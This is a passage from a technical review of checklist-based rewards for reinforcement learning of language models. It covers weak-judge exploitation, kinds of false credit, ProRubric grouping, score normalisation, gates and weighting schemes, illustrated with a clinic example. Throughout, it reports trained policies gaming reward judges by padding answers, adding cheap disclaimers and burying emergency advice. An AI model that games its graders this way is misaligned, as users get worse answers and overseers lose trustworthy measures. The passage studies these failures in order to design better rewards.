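Suppose the clinic's policy newly earns credit for the warning about swelling, which has a weight of 6, and for four lighter criteria. The panel rejects the warning because the reply mentions only "serious reactions", and it also rejects one of the lighter criteria. The exploitation rate is then 7/10. A criterion rejected by only two panel members does not count as exploited, so the measure probably understates the problem.

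With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. With the weak judge, two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% on the medical prompts and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The exploitation rate can rise because a policy gains more false credit or because it runs out of genuine improvements, so a rise doesn't prove that the answers got worse. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 350 and was still 0.360 at step 450. On HealthBench, the same policy rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and then fell to 27.7, while the policy with the strong judge reached 31.6. By these measures, the policy trained with the weak judge still improved, but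 less than it could have.

There is less reason to trust the panel when it disagrees with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with experts' verdicts on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each subject. On macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weighs passes and failures equally, the panel members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been correct.

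### Three kinds of false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits, which the researchers sorted with the help of language models. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge passed an answer that met only some of them. At the clinic, a judge might pass "tells the patient not to stop the tablets before speaking to the prescriber" when the reply says to keep taking the tablets but never mentions the prescriber. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the exact point, such as "allergic reactions" for swelling of the tongue.

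The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of different kinds of false credit was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policies therefore seem to have produced more near misses of familiar kinds rather than new ways to exploit the judge.

Designers could split compound criteria into single points, which would make partial answers easier to spot. But if the reward is a weighted sum, a policy could then get half the credit for giving half the advice.

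### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Asking three large models to grade every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the checklist into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculated how probable the same policy found each answer with and without the checklist in its instructions. The self-internalization gap is

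Δ = average of (ℓ without the checklist − ℓ with the checklist)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). Δ is normally negative because the answers are more probable under the instructions that produced them. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the checklist what it would write with it.

Within each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end of training, so with a weak judge it could not show when to stop. For the three policy sizes trained with the weak medical judge, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score. Stopping at the peak of the training score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so Δ worked as a stopping signal, but there was little loss to prevent in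 these runs.

Δ measures progress towards satisfying the checklist, so it doesn't protect against a bad checklist. In the strong-judge runs, Δ was still improving at the final checkpoint, even though judges that weren't shown the checklist preferred the untrained model to that checkpoint.

In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the medical checklist, about twice the best score of the weak-judge policy without the checklist. A designer who can show the model the criteria may gain more from doing so than from training, at least on the listed items.

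### Better by the checklist, worse overall

The panel of three models next compared answers from the untrained model and the final strong-judge medical policy on 500 prompts. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the checklist, both on these prompts and on HealthBench:

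| Rating without the checklist | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to the content of the checklists. In a sample of 12,956 items, 90.2% of the total weight went to items that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to items that rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. This imbalance is hard to prevent because a designer can list the facts an answer should contain but can't foresee every way it might mislead or ramble.

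During training, the pass rate on items about inclusion rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate on items about correctness and avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The pass rate for safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual statements carried about half of the total weight, but their pass rate rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. The policy seems to have gained the easiest points first, since a disclaimer is much easier to add than a correct fact.

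The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, checkpoints that satisfied more of the checklist items about what to include tended to give longer answers with more false claims. The share of claims that were false did not rise with the pass rate, so a patient would read more errors only because the answers made more claims. These are correlations from one training run, and the researchers did not test whether changing the mix of criteria would prevent the decline.

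The panel's instructions for judging without the checklist also favoured the untrained model. Judges were told to score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This rule is sensible for medical advice, but it probably accounts for some of the 78.4% preference.

The effect was much weaker on HealthBench. Among prompts where the panel had a clear majority both with and without the checklist, the panel judging without it preferred the untrained model on only 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced checklists, which give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoidance. But the policy did not train on those checklists, and the judges behind the 57% figure did not see them. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less on these prompts, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

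GPT-5.4's overall rating fell less with the strong training judge than with the weak one. In medicine it fell by 0.95 with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science it fell by 0.31 with the strong judge and 1.65 with the weak one.

These ratings also show how a composite reward could have missed the decline. The panel's average pass rate rose from 0.292 to 0.427, while the overall rating, rescaled to 0–1, fell from 0.65 to 0.48. With w at the clinic's setting of 0.7, R would have risen from 0.40 to 0.44 even if the holistic score were accurate. R would have fallen only if w were below about 0.56. A policy trained on R would have written different answers, so this calculation shows only how R would have ranked these two models.

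### The case against the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the damage with criteria instead of overall impressions. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with three random seeds and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score the results on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each prompt, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that practising physicians wrote to check whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

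Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers repeated the 4B runs, testing every 50 steps, and found that much of the drop in appropriateness came early, with scores falling from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained policy's reply was 10,890 characters long and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that the reply should not bury an emergency referral in verbose text.

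The paper explains this by the way the pass rate adds up criteria. A policy's expected pass rate is the weighted average of its probabilities of satisfying each criterion. Raising the probability for one criterion by 0.1 therefore always adds the same amount, however hard the criterion is and whatever else the answer contains. If two criteria have equal weight, a reminder to drink water adds as much as a correct decision about emergency care. The reminder takes almost no effort, whereas the decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy may not have. Heavier weights help only if they outweigh the difference in difficulty. At the clinic, the warning about swelling adds six times as much as a light criterion, but a policy that finds light criteria ten times as easy to learn would still get more reward for the same effort from those. The paper presents this as an argument about incentives,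 not as a proof of what training will do.

Two other papers object to the sum for similar reasons. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) withholds credit for additional criteria when a response fails essential ones, and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a sum ignores dependencies among criteria.

### Grouping the criteria

The proposed alternative, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups before training. A group counts only if all its items hold:

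group verdict = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here qᵢ is 1 if the response complies with item i and 0 if it does not. If the item names something to avoid, qᵢ is 1 when the response avoids it. Each group's weight is the sum of its items' weights, and the reward is the weighted share of groups that count.

Suppose the clinic puts its two heavy criteria in one group with a weight of 12, and its eight light ones in two groups of four, each with a weight of 4. The rewrite in the earlier example met every light criterion but omitted the warning about swelling, so its checklist pass rate was 14/20, or 0.7. With groups, its pass rate falls to 8/20, or 0.4, because the advice not to stop the tablets no longer earns any points without the warning.

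The value of an item now depends on the rest of its group. If the four light items in a group succeed independently, raising the probability of one by 0.1 adds 0.0025 to the expected reward when the other three each have a probability of 0.5, and about 0.015 when they each have a probability of 0.9. Under the sum, it always adds 0.005. Grouping therefore reduces the incentive to pick up isolated points and increases the incentive to complete a group that is nearly finished. Gains in one group can still compensate for losses in another, since the final reward is a sum of the groups.

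ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description ending with a failure clause, which specifies a fault that cancels the whole group's credit. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups. The group on recognising an emergency earns no credit if, for example, the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. Because failure clauses can include faults that no original criterion covers, the full method changes the checklist's content as well as how its results are combined.

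### Editing answers before training

If a sum gives too much credit for easy points, this should be visible in the reward before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, on a scale from 0 to 100. They did the same for groups that kept the original wording and for implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one score.

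| Edit | Sum | Groups, original wording | One score for the checklist | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysis | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

This directly measures compensation. Under the summed reward, an answer that lost its key recommendation but named one more checklist item would gain about 6 points, assuming the two effects add. Naming only the general topic did not raise the score (−0.4), so the judge required something recognisable from the checklist.

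None of the four rewards fell much when the recommendation was missing. With groups, this may be because the untrained model's answers often failed the relevant group already, so omitting the recommendation could not lower that group's score further. The test therefore shows that grouping stops filler from earning reward, but not that it protects the most important advice.

### What the controls rule out

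The researchers then trained the 4B policy with each of these rewards, and with other changes that kept the sum. Each result in the table is an average over three runs, except the untrained model's.

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, criteria reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
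| Sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Length alone does not explain the drop in appropriateness. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. The researchers also tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicate or formatting criteria, and penalised needless tests, but this reweighting didn't help either. A KL penalty of 0.01 reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness. Raising the penalty to 0.04 restored most of the lost appropriateness by keeping the policy close to the untrained model.

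Changing the aggregation helped. Grouping the checklist items in their original wording recovered almost a third of the lost appropriateness, and giving the whole checklist a single score recovered slightly more. Gunjal and colleagues had also obtained their best results with a single checklist score, and they warned that fixed weighted sums can be brittle.

Requiring every item in a group to hold was not essential. A version of ProRubric with partial credit reached 36.3, and one that merged the whole checklist into a single group reached 36.9. Neither version scores each item separately and then adds up the scores.

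The size of the effect varied considerably with the judge. GPT-5.6-luna scored the untrained model at 33.7 and the policy trained on the sum at 14.4, and ranked the methods in much the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the training judge, and its appropriateness scores fell from 78.0 to 69.8, less than a third of the drop that DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured.

In DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scoring, no reward brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric with a KL penalty of 0.04 came closest, at 53.6, but the resulting model's coverage was only 28.4, so it had learned little. In Doubao-lite's scoring, however, ProRubric with partial credit reached 78.7, slightly above the untrained model's 78.0.

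Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to 35.1. Each example was the answer with the highest checklist score out of six, so selecting by checklist does not necessarily do harm. But the answers may have come from a source that writes better than Qwen3-4B, and the gains from imitating them could have hidden any harm from the selection.

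### Missing criteria or additive aggregation

The experiments support both explanations. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them is the cleanest test of the sum, and it raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion raised appropriateness by 8.2 points. The added criterion is whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking.

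The two changes also seem to address mostly different problems. ProRubric without the extra criterion gained 10.8 points over the sum. With the criterion, it reached 43.1, close to the 45.0 expected if the two gains added. Combining the criterion with one score for the checklist gave 44.1, also close to the expected 44.9.

Both results have caveats. The added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so a gain on the physicians' criteria is unsurprising. Whether an answer passed the added criterion also depended mainly on its length. Adding checklist terms to answers raised the share that failed from 54% to 82%, but removing the key sentence raised it only to 57%.

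Aggregation may not be the only reason a single score succeeds. A judge that reads the whole answer can also apply its own standards, which partly makes up for missing criteria. In the editing test, the judge that gave a single score deducted 4.5 points for a needless test, although the checklists did not forbid it.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also blame both causes. They trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts and sorted the criteria into five categories, such as factual reliability and communication style. While the total reward rose, the score on conciseness criteria fell steadily. It fell because heavier categories outweighed conciseness, not because the checklists left it out.

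Their remedy for this imbalance compares the sampled answers within each category, puts the differences on a common scale and averages the categories equally. It raised the average Arena-Hard score over the last third of training from 67.4 to 72.5, and it beat randomly removing criteria, as proposed in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). Averaging the categories equally without the common scale lowered the score to 64.8, because categories with widely spread scores then dominated. Xia and colleagues also added a separate preference score to fill gaps in the checklist, which helped further. Even the plain sum stayed above the untrained model's 61.8 on this test.

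In the medical results, better aggregation and better criteria each recover roughly a third of the lost appropriateness. About 11 points of the loss remain even with both changes, perhaps because group scores are still summed and longer answers still earn more reward. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

### Science, dialogue and writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. For comparison across subjects, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers to 200 prompts from each subject on four general criteria, including whether the answer avoided redundancy. Two judges also compared answers in pairs without a checklist. The last two columns give the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on the sum.

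| Subject | Change in appropriateness, sum | Change, ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges disagreed almost completely. The trained policy's answers were more complete but very repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra content worth the length, but GPT-5.6-luna did not. So whether training made these answers worse depends on how much readers mind the length.

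The case against the sum is also weaker in science. Neither groups with the original wording nor one score for the checklist recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so its rewritten descriptions must account for much of the difference. The science checklists often required derivations, and naming an item without analysing it earned nothing there.

The trained policies wrote better according to both judges, even though the reward favoured padding. In the editing test, adding unrequested material to writing answers earned 18.9 points, almost as much as in medicine (22.7), and made the answers more redundant. The points gained by adding material therefore do not explain why writing improved. The researchers suggest that the trained policies may weave new material into the text instead of appending it. However, when they tested this by moving equal amounts of added material,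 its position made little difference to the reward. An incentive to pad an answer evidently does not guarantee that training will make it worse.

### What human experts preferred

All these comparisons use models as the reference judges. On HealthBench's test of graders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians, close to the average physician's 0.65. The gap was wider on criteria for complex responses, where the model scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57.

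Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. On average, they rated the trained model's plans 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the plans from before training.

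The design of this reward may have prevented some of the damage seen in medicine. It penalised plans longer than 750 words, and it gave credit for an item only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general rules, including rules against overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. These rules worked somewhat like a failure clause attached to each item.

However, the experts thought the trained model's plan was more feasible in only 36% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 44%. Scores for cost and effort had risen under the training judge but fallen under Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge.

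After about step 120, the training judge's score continued to rise but no longer matched the stronger judge's. Goel and colleagues noticed that later plans contained more superfluous detail and chose the model from step 100 for the human comparison. The experts' preference therefore applies only to a model from before the over-optimisation became visible.

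## Comparisons of weights and ways of combining the scores

The medical experiments trained on a checklist without a separate holistic score. Weng and colleagues trained on both. In their reward, a language model marks each checklist item yes, part or no (worth 1, 0.5 and 0), and the weighted average of these marks is the checklist score, s_r. The same model also rates the whole response from 0 to 10 without using the checklist, and dividing by 10 gives the holistic score, s_g. If the prompt contains constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required phrase, s_c is the share of them that the response meets. The reward is

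R = (s_r + s_c + αs_g) / (2 + α) if a program can check something

R = (s_r + αs_g) / (1 + α) otherwise

Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1. In the second case, the checklist's weight is w = 1/(1 + α), so α = 1 gives the two scores equal weight. The clinic's w of 0.7 corresponds to an α of about 0.43.

### Ranking and training with both scores

RewardBench v2 tests whether a scorer ranks better responses above worse ones. Weng and colleagues ran it with α = 1 and two judges.

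| Score used for ranking | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as judge | Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 77.0 | 72.2 |
| Holistic only | 80.0 | 66.3 |
| Both | 84.7 | 76.5 |
| Both, plus program checks | 85.1 | 78.1 |

With either judge, combining the two scores beat using the better single score by more than 4 points. The better single score was the holistic one with the first judge and the checklist one with the second, so the best weight probably depends on the judge. These results don't show what that weight is, because α was always 1.

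The gain suggests that the errors in the two scores partly differ, although one model produces both. Some of the gain may just come from averaging two noisy scores. Averaging two holistic ratings from the same judge could show how much, but this comparison did not include that test. The holistic score seems to make up for weaker checklists. When an open model wrote the checklists instead of GPT-5, the checklist-only result fell from 77.0 to 75.0, but the full reward's result fell only from 85.1 to 84.5.

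Weng and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with each version of the reward, using the same prompts and settings. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and WritingBench uses GPT-4.1 to judge writing.

| Reward in training | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Holistic only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Checklist only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
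| Both | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Both, plus program checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Adding the holistic score to the checklist raised the average over these two tests and a third, IFBench, from 47.2 to 47.8. The gains on the individual tests were 0.4 to 1.0 points, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. In ranking, with the same judge, adding the holistic score had gained 7.7 points. Program checks raised the three-test average by another 2.1 points, mostly through better instruction following.

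Program checks also made the reward less noisy. Weng and colleagues scored 16 responses to each of 100 prompts, repeating the scoring ten times on the same responses. When the reward used only the checklist and holistic scores, a response's advantage changed sign in 18.6% of cases, so training would have made the same response more likely after one scoring and less likely after another. With program checks, the rate fell to 11.8%.

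A reward that ranks ordinary responses better does not necessarily resist optimisation better. The responses in RewardBench v2 were not optimised against this reward, whereas a policy trained on it produces whatever responses it overrates. Raychev and colleagues had already found that the more accurate judge was often worse to train with.

Three non-expert annotators compared answers from the model trained with the full reward with those from the untrained model on 150 prompts, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the trained model won 50.7% of the comparisons, tied 40.7% and lost 8.7%, so the training does not seem to have harmed the answers overall. But the annotators did not see answers from a model trained on the checklist alone, so their votes can't show what the holistic score contributed.

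### Lowering the holistic weight during training

Weng and colleagues did not keep α constant during training. At step t it was

α = max(0, 1 − t/800)

On prompts without program checks, the checklist's share of the weight rose from 0.5 at the start to 0.67 at step 400 and 1 at step 800. The researchers reasoned that early responses differ a lot in overall helpfulness and coherence, but later responses to the same prompt become so similar that the holistic score can no longer separate them well. They did not compare this schedule with constant weights or any other schedule.

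If the holistic scores become more alike, their influence on R shrinks even when α stays the same, and lowering α shrinks it further. Lowering α makes sense if the remaining differences between the scores are mostly noise, but the policy has had the most time to exploit the checklist by the end of training.

There is some evidence that long training on checklist items harms overall quality. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained several story-writing models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The medical policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained also improved on the checklist while their overall rating fell.

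One criterion is a much narrower target than a full checklist, and the annotators' preferences suggest that the schedule did not do serious damage in the run they checked. Still, a designer who removes the holistic score from the reward late in training should at least keep measuring it. A better test would be to repeat the training with a constant α and have an outside judge rate responses from both runs at several steps.

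### Nominal and effective weight

The number in the formula is a score's nominal weight. Its effective weight also depends on how much the score varies among the drafts being compared, because a score that is the same for every draft can't affect which one wins. A simple measure of each score's pull on R is

pull of c = w × σ_c

pull of h = (1 − w) × σ_h

where σ_c and σ_h are the standard deviations of the two scores across the drafts.

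Suppose the clinic's drafts have pass rates with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the judge rates half of the drafts 7 and half 8, so the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.05. With equal weights, the weighted pass rate varies four times as much as the weighted rating. At the clinic's w of 0.7, it varies more than nine times as much. The two vary equally only at w = 0.2. If the two scores are uncorrelated and w is 0.5, R has a correlation of 0.97 with the pass rate and only 0.24 with the rating. Equal weights would therefore do little to make the holistic score a check on the checklist.

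Normalising each score separately removes the difference in their spread. The system subtracts each score's mean and divides by its standard deviation before applying the weights. Suppose one draft's pass rate is 0.20 higher than another's, but its rating is one point (0.10) lower. With raw scores and weights of 0.5 each, the first draft wins by 0.05. If the standard deviations are 0.20 for the pass rate and 0.05 for the rating, normalisation puts it one standard deviation ahead on the pass rate and two behind on the rating, so it loses. GRPO's usual normalisation doesn't have this effect, because it divides the combined score by a single number, which leaves the two scores' relative influence unchanged.

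The difference matters in practice, as Xia and colleagues found when they averaged categories of criteria without a common scale.

But normalisation can amplify noise. Weng and colleagues compare two groups of responses, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives both groups advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the differences in the second group may be meaningless. They instead subtract the mean and multiply by 6, which gives −3, 0 and 3 for the first group and −0.3, 0 and 0.3 for the second. In a trial run, this version improved faster and reached a higher peak. Normalising c and h separately carries the same risk. If every draft reads equally well and the ratings differ only because the judge is inconsistent, that inconsistency affects the combined score as much as real differences in the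 pass rate.

Normalising also causes a problem in a revision loop that compares two drafts at a time, because any two different numbers become 1 and −1, however close they are. When c and h favour different drafts, the score with the larger weight therefore always decides, even if the drafts differ only slightly on that score and a lot on the other. The clinic would do better to calculate the standard deviations once, from a large sample of earlier drafts, and use them for every comparison.

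*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* rescales each criterion's scores within a group of responses but limits how far they can move. If every response is above a pass threshold, the scores are stretched to fill the range from 0.5 to 1. If every response is below it, they fill 0 to 0.5, and if some are on each side, they fill 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This helps with criteria such as transcription accuracy, where a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9. The limits also prevent rescaling from giving full credit to any response in a group where every response fails.

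### How much the weights matter

The choice of weights sometimes makes little difference. In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan case reports on rare diseases. The reward had six components, including finding relevant literature, covering the patient's facts, placing images correctly and a general measure of quality. They repeated the training from the same starting point with different weights and averaged four measures of the results.

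| Weights in training | Coverage of facts | Report quality | Average of four measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.30 | 67.23 | 71.68 |
| Equal | 85.08 | 66.47 | 70.93 |
| More on literature search | 84.79 | 66.48 | 70.95 |
| More on quality and images | 83.25 | 66.86 | 70.65 |
| One search component removed | 84.26 | 65.37 | 69.83 |

The four sets of weights that kept every component gave averages within 1.03 points of each other. Each set has only one result, so some of that spread could be chance. Removing the component that rewards finding the original article lowered the average by 1.85 points from the default, more than any change of weights did. Increasing the weight of the quality component from 0.20 to 0.30 did not improve the reports' quality.

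Effective weights may explain part of this. Chu and colleagues note that two components, correct tool use and image placement, tend to reach high scores early. Once nearly every response earns full marks on a component, its weight hardly matters. The noisy-score model from the theory also predicts a flat optimum. If errors are independent, moving w from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the quality of the best of 16 drafts only from 1.44 to 1.41.

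Weights matter much more when the two scores favour different kinds of response, as in the example where the worse draft received the higher combined score whenever w exceeded 0.25. Even then, changing the weights may not be enough. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, tripling the weight of critical criteria did not improve appropriateness.

### Weights based on difficulty

Some designers give more weight to the items that responses most often fail. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to score AI agents that repair and maintain computer systems. An agent's score is the weighted share of checks it passes, with weights calculated once from the test results and then kept fixed. The agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% on whether the repair lasted and 38.9% on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. Without extra weight for the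 harder checks, an agent could score well while regularly failing to clean up.

A difficult check is not necessarily an important one, however. If the weights were proportional to these failure rates (Gao and colleagues' formula may differ), a check on cleaning up would count about seven times as much as a check on whether the system worked. InfraBench is also a test rather than a training reward. Frozen weights keep its scores comparable, but during training they would stop matching the items' difficulty as the policy improved.

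Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, recalculate the weights for each group of responses instead. They first estimate how far each criterion is already satisfied, P, by averaging its scores across the group, with high-reward responses counting more. The new weight is proportional to

old weight × (1 − P)²

apart from a small constant that stops it reaching zero. They then rescale the weights so that their total stays the same. If two criteria start with equal weights and have P values of 0.9 and 0.4, the second ends up with 36 times the weight of the first.

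They trained three models with this rule and several others, then averaged the results on six tests covering general requests, writing, science and health.

| Rule for combining criteria | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Gate | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Lowest criterion score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Sum, equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
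| Sum, weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward, from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Focal Reward beat the best plain sum by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Replacing equal weights with weights chosen by GPT-4o changed the plain sum's result by less than 1 point, which again suggests that modest changes in fixed weights have little effect.

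Moving weight to unsatisfied criteria is risky, since a criterion may remain unsatisfied because it is badly worded or doesn't apply to the prompt. At the clinic, good replies might keep failing an item about asking for the patient's blood pressure readings because the patient has already given them. Focal Reward would then increasingly push the policy to ask again. The rule treats difficult and bad criteria the same way, so someone should read the criteria that gain the most weight.

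### Gates

A gate withholds the reward unless a response meets certain essential criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the reward is

R = m × (weighted sum of the rescaled criterion scores)

where m is 0 if the response fails any essential criterion, or only partly satisfies two or more of them, and otherwise 1. A second gate sets the reward to 0 for faults such as endless repetition.

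This gate can be stricter than it looks because it uses the rescaled scores. Suppose a response has raw scores of 0.95 on two essential criteria, and other responses in its group score 0.99 on each. After rescaling, neither of its scores is 1, so it counts as only partly satisfying both criteria and earns nothing.

The paper compares this reward with one based only on whether the final answer was correct, using a model that handles images and text. On three sets of training data, the new reward raised the average score over 15 tests from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. It added a checklist, program checks, rescaling and the gate all at once, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

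Huang and colleagues' comparison better isolates the effect of the rule for combining scores. Models trained with their gated reward averaged 3 to 5 points lower than those trained with plain sums. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests, the largest model scored 63.4 before this training and 57.5 after training with the gated reward. However, these tests measure average quality, and a clinic might accept somewhat clumsier replies if fewer of them omitted an emergency warning.

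### Quality multipliers

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, multiply the checklist score by a measure of overall quality:

R = min(c, U) × (1 + Q)/2

U measures how well the evidence supports the response's claims as a whole, so a response full of unsupported claims can't earn a high reward through its checklist score. Q is the lowest of the ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. The multiplier runs from 0.5 to 1, so a response with a perfect checklist score earns half of the reward even if Q is 0.

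*MetaRubric* also changed how the judge scores individual criteria, because ordinary judges often gave credit for content that wasn't there. The paper tested this by taking 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and removing everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. The new judge separately rates whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three ratings.

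With *MetaRubric*, Qwen3-4B scored 13.02 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. However, it scored 13.28 without any of *MetaRubric*'s changes to the reward when trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant that, among other differences, does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Removing the checks for content and evidence from *MetaRubric* lowered the score by 1.22 points. The multiplier's effect is unknown because Fan and Yoon never removed it and ran each version of the training only once.

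*MetaRubric* also adjusts its weights during training, but only by up to about 20%, and it never lets a minor criterion outweigh a more serious one. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model from the start with the final checklist and weights, it scored 9.04, barely above the untrained model's 8.83. Criteria and weights that suit the end of training may not suit the beginning, although a single run is weak evidence for this.

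### A gate and a product on the same drafts

Two drafts from the clinic show how these rules differ. One omits the warning about swelling, satisfies every other criterion and is padded, so c = 0.7 and h = 0.5. The other satisfies both heavy criteria but only one light one, so c = 0.65 and h = 0.6. The last two columns of the table show the gain from a small improvement to a much weaker draft, which satisfies six light criteria and neither heavy one (c = 0.3 and h = 0.3).

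| Rule | Draft without the warning | Draft with the warning | Weak draft, one more light criterion | Weak draft, one more rating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 0.7c + 0.3h | 0.640 | 0.635 | +0.035 | +0.030 |
| Sum with a gate on the heavy criteria | 0 | 0.635 | 0 | 0 |
| Product, c × h | 0.350 | 0.390 | +0.015 | +0.030 |
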